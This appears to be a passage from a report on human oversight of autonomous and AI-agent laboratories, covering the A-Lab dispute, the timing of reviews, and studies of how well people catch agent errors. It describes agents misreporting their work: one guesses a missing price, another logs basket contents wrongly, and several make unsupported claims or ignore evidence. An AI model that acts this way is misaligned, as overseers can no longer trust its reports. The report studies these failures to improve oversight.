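The pilots don't yet support the idea of microscopes searching for molecules at all hours, "no humans necessary", which is how Forlini (2026) introduced MHS in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists*. Anthropic itself says Claude's spatial and physical reasoning needs expert oversight, and people at both QuEra and Genentech had to correct the agent's understanding of the equipment.

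### Which silent changes a typed interface can prevent

A typed interface, which can check each argument's form, unit and range, would stop some of the errors described earlier and let others through:

| Error | Would a typed interface stop it? |
|---|---|
| The pump receives 30 mL/h as 30 mL/min | Yes, if the unit travels with the number |
| The sputtering machine ignores an abbreviated parameter name | Yes, if the interface rejects unknown names |
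| A driver clips 30 to 10 and reports success | Yes, if the interface refuses the value before the driver sees it |
| The ALD reactor grows zinc oxide instead of alumina | No, because both are valid requests |
| The argon and nitrogen labels are swapped | No, because the description is wrong |
| The beamline program ignores its minimum step | No, because the configured value is valid |
| The microscope's walker jams | No, unless a sensor reports its position |

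Calibration lies between these groups. A type check would have accepted the outdated carbon rate used for the first sputtered mirrors, because it was a valid number in the right unit. If the record had included the calibration's date and conditions, ordinary software could have blocked the rate's use after a set time or a change to the machine. Someone would still have had to choose the time limit, and the rate could have changed before then.

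## The A-Lab dispute and the case for human review

A robotic laboratory can send every command correctly and still misidentify its products. Outside chemists say this happened at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders. In November 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days without human intervention. They corrected the paper in January 2026, and people now check the laboratory's data.

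### How the A-Lab judged its own results

In the 2023 system, specialised models trained on published recipes, rather than a general-purpose language model, chose the ingredients and temperature for each target (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). Robots then weighed, mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument measured the product. If the software estimated that the target made up more than half of the powder, it recorded a success. Otherwise another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

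By Bragg's law, explained earlier, a crystalline powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks. Most powders contain several crystalline substances, or phases, whose peaks can overlap. Chemists separate them with a method called Rietveld refinement. They assume a set of crystal structures, calculate the pattern these would give, and adjust details such as the atomic spacing until the calculation matches the measurement. The usual measure of the mismatch is

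R_wp = √[Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ²],

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at each angle, cᵢ is the calculated one, and wᵢ gives more weight to the more precise points.

A low R_wp means the assumed structures can explain the pattern, but other structures might explain it equally well. The A-Lab's refinement software learned by trial and error to lower R_wp in as few steps as possible. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The laboratory then used it on targets that together contained dozens of elements.

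### What the critics found

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published patterns. The A-Lab team had classed 36 products as full successes, including two that needed human help, and another seven as partial successes. The critics found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36.

| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
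|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound is correct but already known | 3 |

Each element in an ordered crystal has its own positions, whereas in a disordered one, elements such as magnesium and nickel share the same positions at random. The database that supplied the targets contains only ordered structures. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew, and that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

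One example is Mg₃NiO₄, which formed after people reground and reheated the powder. The predicted ordered structure would produce an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit, a, pointed to a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. In such mixtures a changes almost linearly with the share of nickel, x:

a = (1 − x) × 4.214 + x × 4.172 ångströms.

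The reported value of 4.203 gives x ≈ 0.26, so about a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel, which matches the recipe. The right ingredients had reacted, but the product was a type of mixture chemists had studied for years.

In other cases, better refinement would not have helped. For example, the A-Lab reported an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony, but tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions give nearly identical diffraction patterns. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore calls for independent measurements of a different type, and for separate counts of the compounds that a laboratory attempts, reports and confirms.

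### The reply and the correction

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, raised his concerns within days of publication and wrote to *Nature*, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. In that reply, quoted in Chemistry World (2024), he conceded, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement," but added that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what a person could do outside it.

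More than two years after the original paper, *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reported a manual re-analysis that outside reviewers had assessed. The team removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake. It confirmed 36 of the other 40 and found the X-ray evidence inconclusive for four. The success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57). The team also explained that "new" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science.

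The correction doesn't settle the whole dispute, because the corrected paper counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success, whereas the critics regard many of these versions as known compounds. A robot that makes 36 of 57 requested materials is still useful, but the result is much weaker evidence that the laboratory can discover materials.

The original paper had 16 authors and passed *Nature*'s peer review, so people had already reviewed the claims. The critics added expertise in crystallography and tested whether known compounds could explain the same patterns. A requirement for human review therefore needs to specify both the expertise reviewers must have and the tests they must run.

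### When people step in now

The A-Lab still runs through the night. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the robots stop when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student receives an alert and can log in to look through the cameras. Szymanski and colleagues had earlier reported such interruptions at an average rate of about 3.9% over 2,455 samples. All of them came from mechanical or communication faults, and a misread X-ray pattern does not stop the robots.

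People now also check the diffraction patterns. Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) used the A-Lab to test a rule of thumb for how hot two powders must be to react, in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*. The robots heated 1,035 pairs. Software called Dara identified the products, and human experts confirmed each identification or redid the refinement by hand. The team excluded 26 samples that the robots could not recover as powder and nine with poor refinements. Only 25% of the remaining pairs had reacted with each other, so the rule usually set the temperature too low, a conclusion that depends on identifying the products correctly.

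A newer version of the laboratory, inside a sealed glovebox, does use language-model agents. In a search for battery materials, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, had agents built on GPT-5 design 263 of 352 samples over 53 days. People took part at several points:

- They wrote the feasibility and safety rules that every proposed experiment had to pass.
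- They sealed the samples for X-ray measurement and loaded the cells for electrical tests.
- They inspected any electrical measurement that the software could not fit well.
- They re-inspected all the X-ray patterns after the campaign.

The final inspection showed that the software identified the major phases correctly throughout, but missed some minor impurities and sometimes fitted several phases to a single peak. The team also updated the conductivity values of 13 samples during the campaign because of problems in the analysis. The agents could have based some choices on the old values.

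Atomic order came up again, because the agents often used it to explain why one material conducted better than another. The laboratory had no instrument that could test this explanation.

### Four moments for review

A person can review an experiment before it starts, before each action, while it runs or when the data arrive. Different errors are visible at each point.

| Moment | What a person can catch | What usually gets through |
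|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | A compound someone has already made, a dangerous mixture, a poor definition of success | Faults in carrying out the plan |
| Approving each action | An unrequested step, a wrong number on the screen | A value that changes after approval, a sensible action based on a false reading |
| Watching the run | A jam, a spill, foam in a well | A run that looks normal |
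| Checking the data | A poor fit, a missing peak, an impossible value | Two states that produce the same data |

At the A-Lab, a crystallographer could have compared the targets with known disordered compounds before synthesis began. Approving all 353 recipes one by one would probably have added little, and watching the robots would not have helped, because the critics objected to the targets and the analysis. A reviewer who examined the data carefully could have caught the poor fits and the missing peak in Mg₃NiO₄, but could not have determined from the data whether the tin and antimony atoms were ordered.

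Checking the data is often the only way to detect a silent failure, as when the operator at Boston College rejected an agent's claim to have resolved the crystal lattice. But this check comes too late to prevent a broken instrument or a lost sample, so actions that could do lasting harm need a hard limit or approval beforehand.

In a closed loop, the data check also has to come before the next decision. The glovebox laboratory produced fewer than seven samples a day on average, and each heating cycle took about 21 hours. At ten minutes per pattern, a person could have reviewed them all in little more than an hour a day and corrected the agents' data during the campaign.

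### How many errors do overseers catch?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how well people notice mistakes by Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks on the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The results are more worrying for laboratories because the tasks were much simpler than reading a diffraction pattern.

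In the first study, each participant supervised three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket held two.

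The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

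In the third study, the researchers compared the standard display with one that combined the checklist and links to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes per answer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
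| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when recognising an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster and more confident but did not change how many errors they recognised. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a real improvement. However, half of the answers were wrong, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare, as they would be with a reliable agent.

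### Why the agent's report is not enough

Reviewers who save time by reading the agent's own summary may get an account that doesn't reflect the data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific areas. Some runs used simulated experiments, and in one set-up an agent operated a real atomic force microscope. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the researchers annotated 619 tasks step by step. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them, made claims without any support in 53%, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

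These figures probably overstate the problem for current agents, since Science News reports that the team had not yet tested reasoning models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models can update probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires and stay consistent over more than ten data points. Updating probabilities is a narrower skill than noticing during an experiment that a result matters. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), published a month later, found that agents sometimes repaired a system they could not explain, and that they can obtain the evidence needed to identify a cause and still fail to use it in their conclusion.

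The harness can make agents use evidence more reliably. In the glovebox laboratory, one agent was assigned only to find abnormal results and propose experiments to explain them. It found signs of unreacted powder in a sample heated to 450 °C and raised the temperature in later experiments, to as much as 550 °C. A closely related material then conducted about three times as well.

For an X-ray measurement, a reviewer should see the measured pattern, the calculated pattern and the difference between them before reading the agent's conclusion. Reading the model's full reasoning is not a practical alternative. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that these records are usually too long for people to review and can leave out what influenced the answer.

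### Fewer approvals, in better places

Frequent approval requests can teach people to click "yes". A similar effect occurs in hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many overrides were justified because the warning did not matter for that patient, but frequent irrelevant warnings make it easier to miss an important one.

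Some participants in the browsing studies stopped checking even during a one-hour session, though the studies did not measure fatigue. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another predicted that they would check only some of the requirements because there were so many.

Approving every tool call also takes time. The Toronto agent made 465 calls in its main campaign. At 30 seconds each, a person would have needed almost four hours to approve them, and the instrument would have stood idle whenever that person slept.

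A laboratory can catch more errors in the same review time if people check only the riskiest actions. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 200 actions, four of them wrong. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action takes 100 minutes and catches one error. Suppose ordinary software instead picks out the ten riskiest actions, including three of the wrong ones. The reviewer can then spend ten minutes on each. If the extra time lets them recognise 80% of the errors they see, they will catch 2.4 on average in the same 100 minutes. If the software picks out only one of the four errors, the average falls to 0.8, slightly worse than checking every action.

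Software can flag actions for human review if they are irreversible, new to the laboratory or close to a limit. It can also flag poor fits, as it did in the glovebox laboratory, but a wrong structure may fit well, so a person should also check some unflagged results at random. If 60 random results contain no errors, the 3/n rule used earlier puts the error rate below about 5%. This sample would reveal a systematic fault in the analysis software but could easily miss a single misidentified compound, so a team should check every result it intends to announce.

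### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose the software and a person each catch 80% of errors, so each misses 20%. If their misses are independent, together they miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If they miss exactly the same errors, the person adds nothing and 20% still get through. For cases in between, let m be the share that each check misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

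m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 12%, three times the figure for independent checks.

A person who sees the software's answer first is likely to miss some of the same things it missed. One participant in the browsing studies complained that an agent's citations lead the reviewer to follow the agent's reasoning. A crystallographer could avoid this by proposing likely phases before seeing the software's list.

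An independent check helps only if it can tell the possible states apart, as with the extra sensors for the tunnelling microscope. A chemical analysis could not distinguish the ordered and disordered versions of the oxide of lead, tin and antimony, because both contain the same elements in the same amounts.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly reject 10% of good results, and either can block a result, together they block 19% of good results.

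### What review costs and what the law may require

Checking the 1,000 usable samples in the A-Lab's reaction study would take a person about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, at ten minutes per pattern. The X-ray instrument needs only eight minutes per sample and can run unattended, so full review can become the slowest step in an automated laboratory. That much review was reasonable here because other researchers will use the data to train models, and a wrong label would carry over into those models' predictions.

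Reviewers also make mistakes, and agents can catch some of them, as the beamline audit showed. Experts may also disagree with each other. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the A-Lab's data from published images, and they did not claim their own refinements were definitive. Publishing the raw patterns, as Walters and colleagues have done for their whole dataset, lets others repeat the analysis.

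Medicine manufacturers may face a requirement for human review. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, an addition on AI to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The consultation closed in October 2025, and the final wording may differ. The draft says that manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In less critical applications, qualified staff must make sure that the output is suitable for its purpose. If a company relies on human review to justify testing a model less, it has to keep records of that review and may have to check every output. These records would show how often reviewers reject an output, but the company would have to plant known errors to find out how many reviewers miss.
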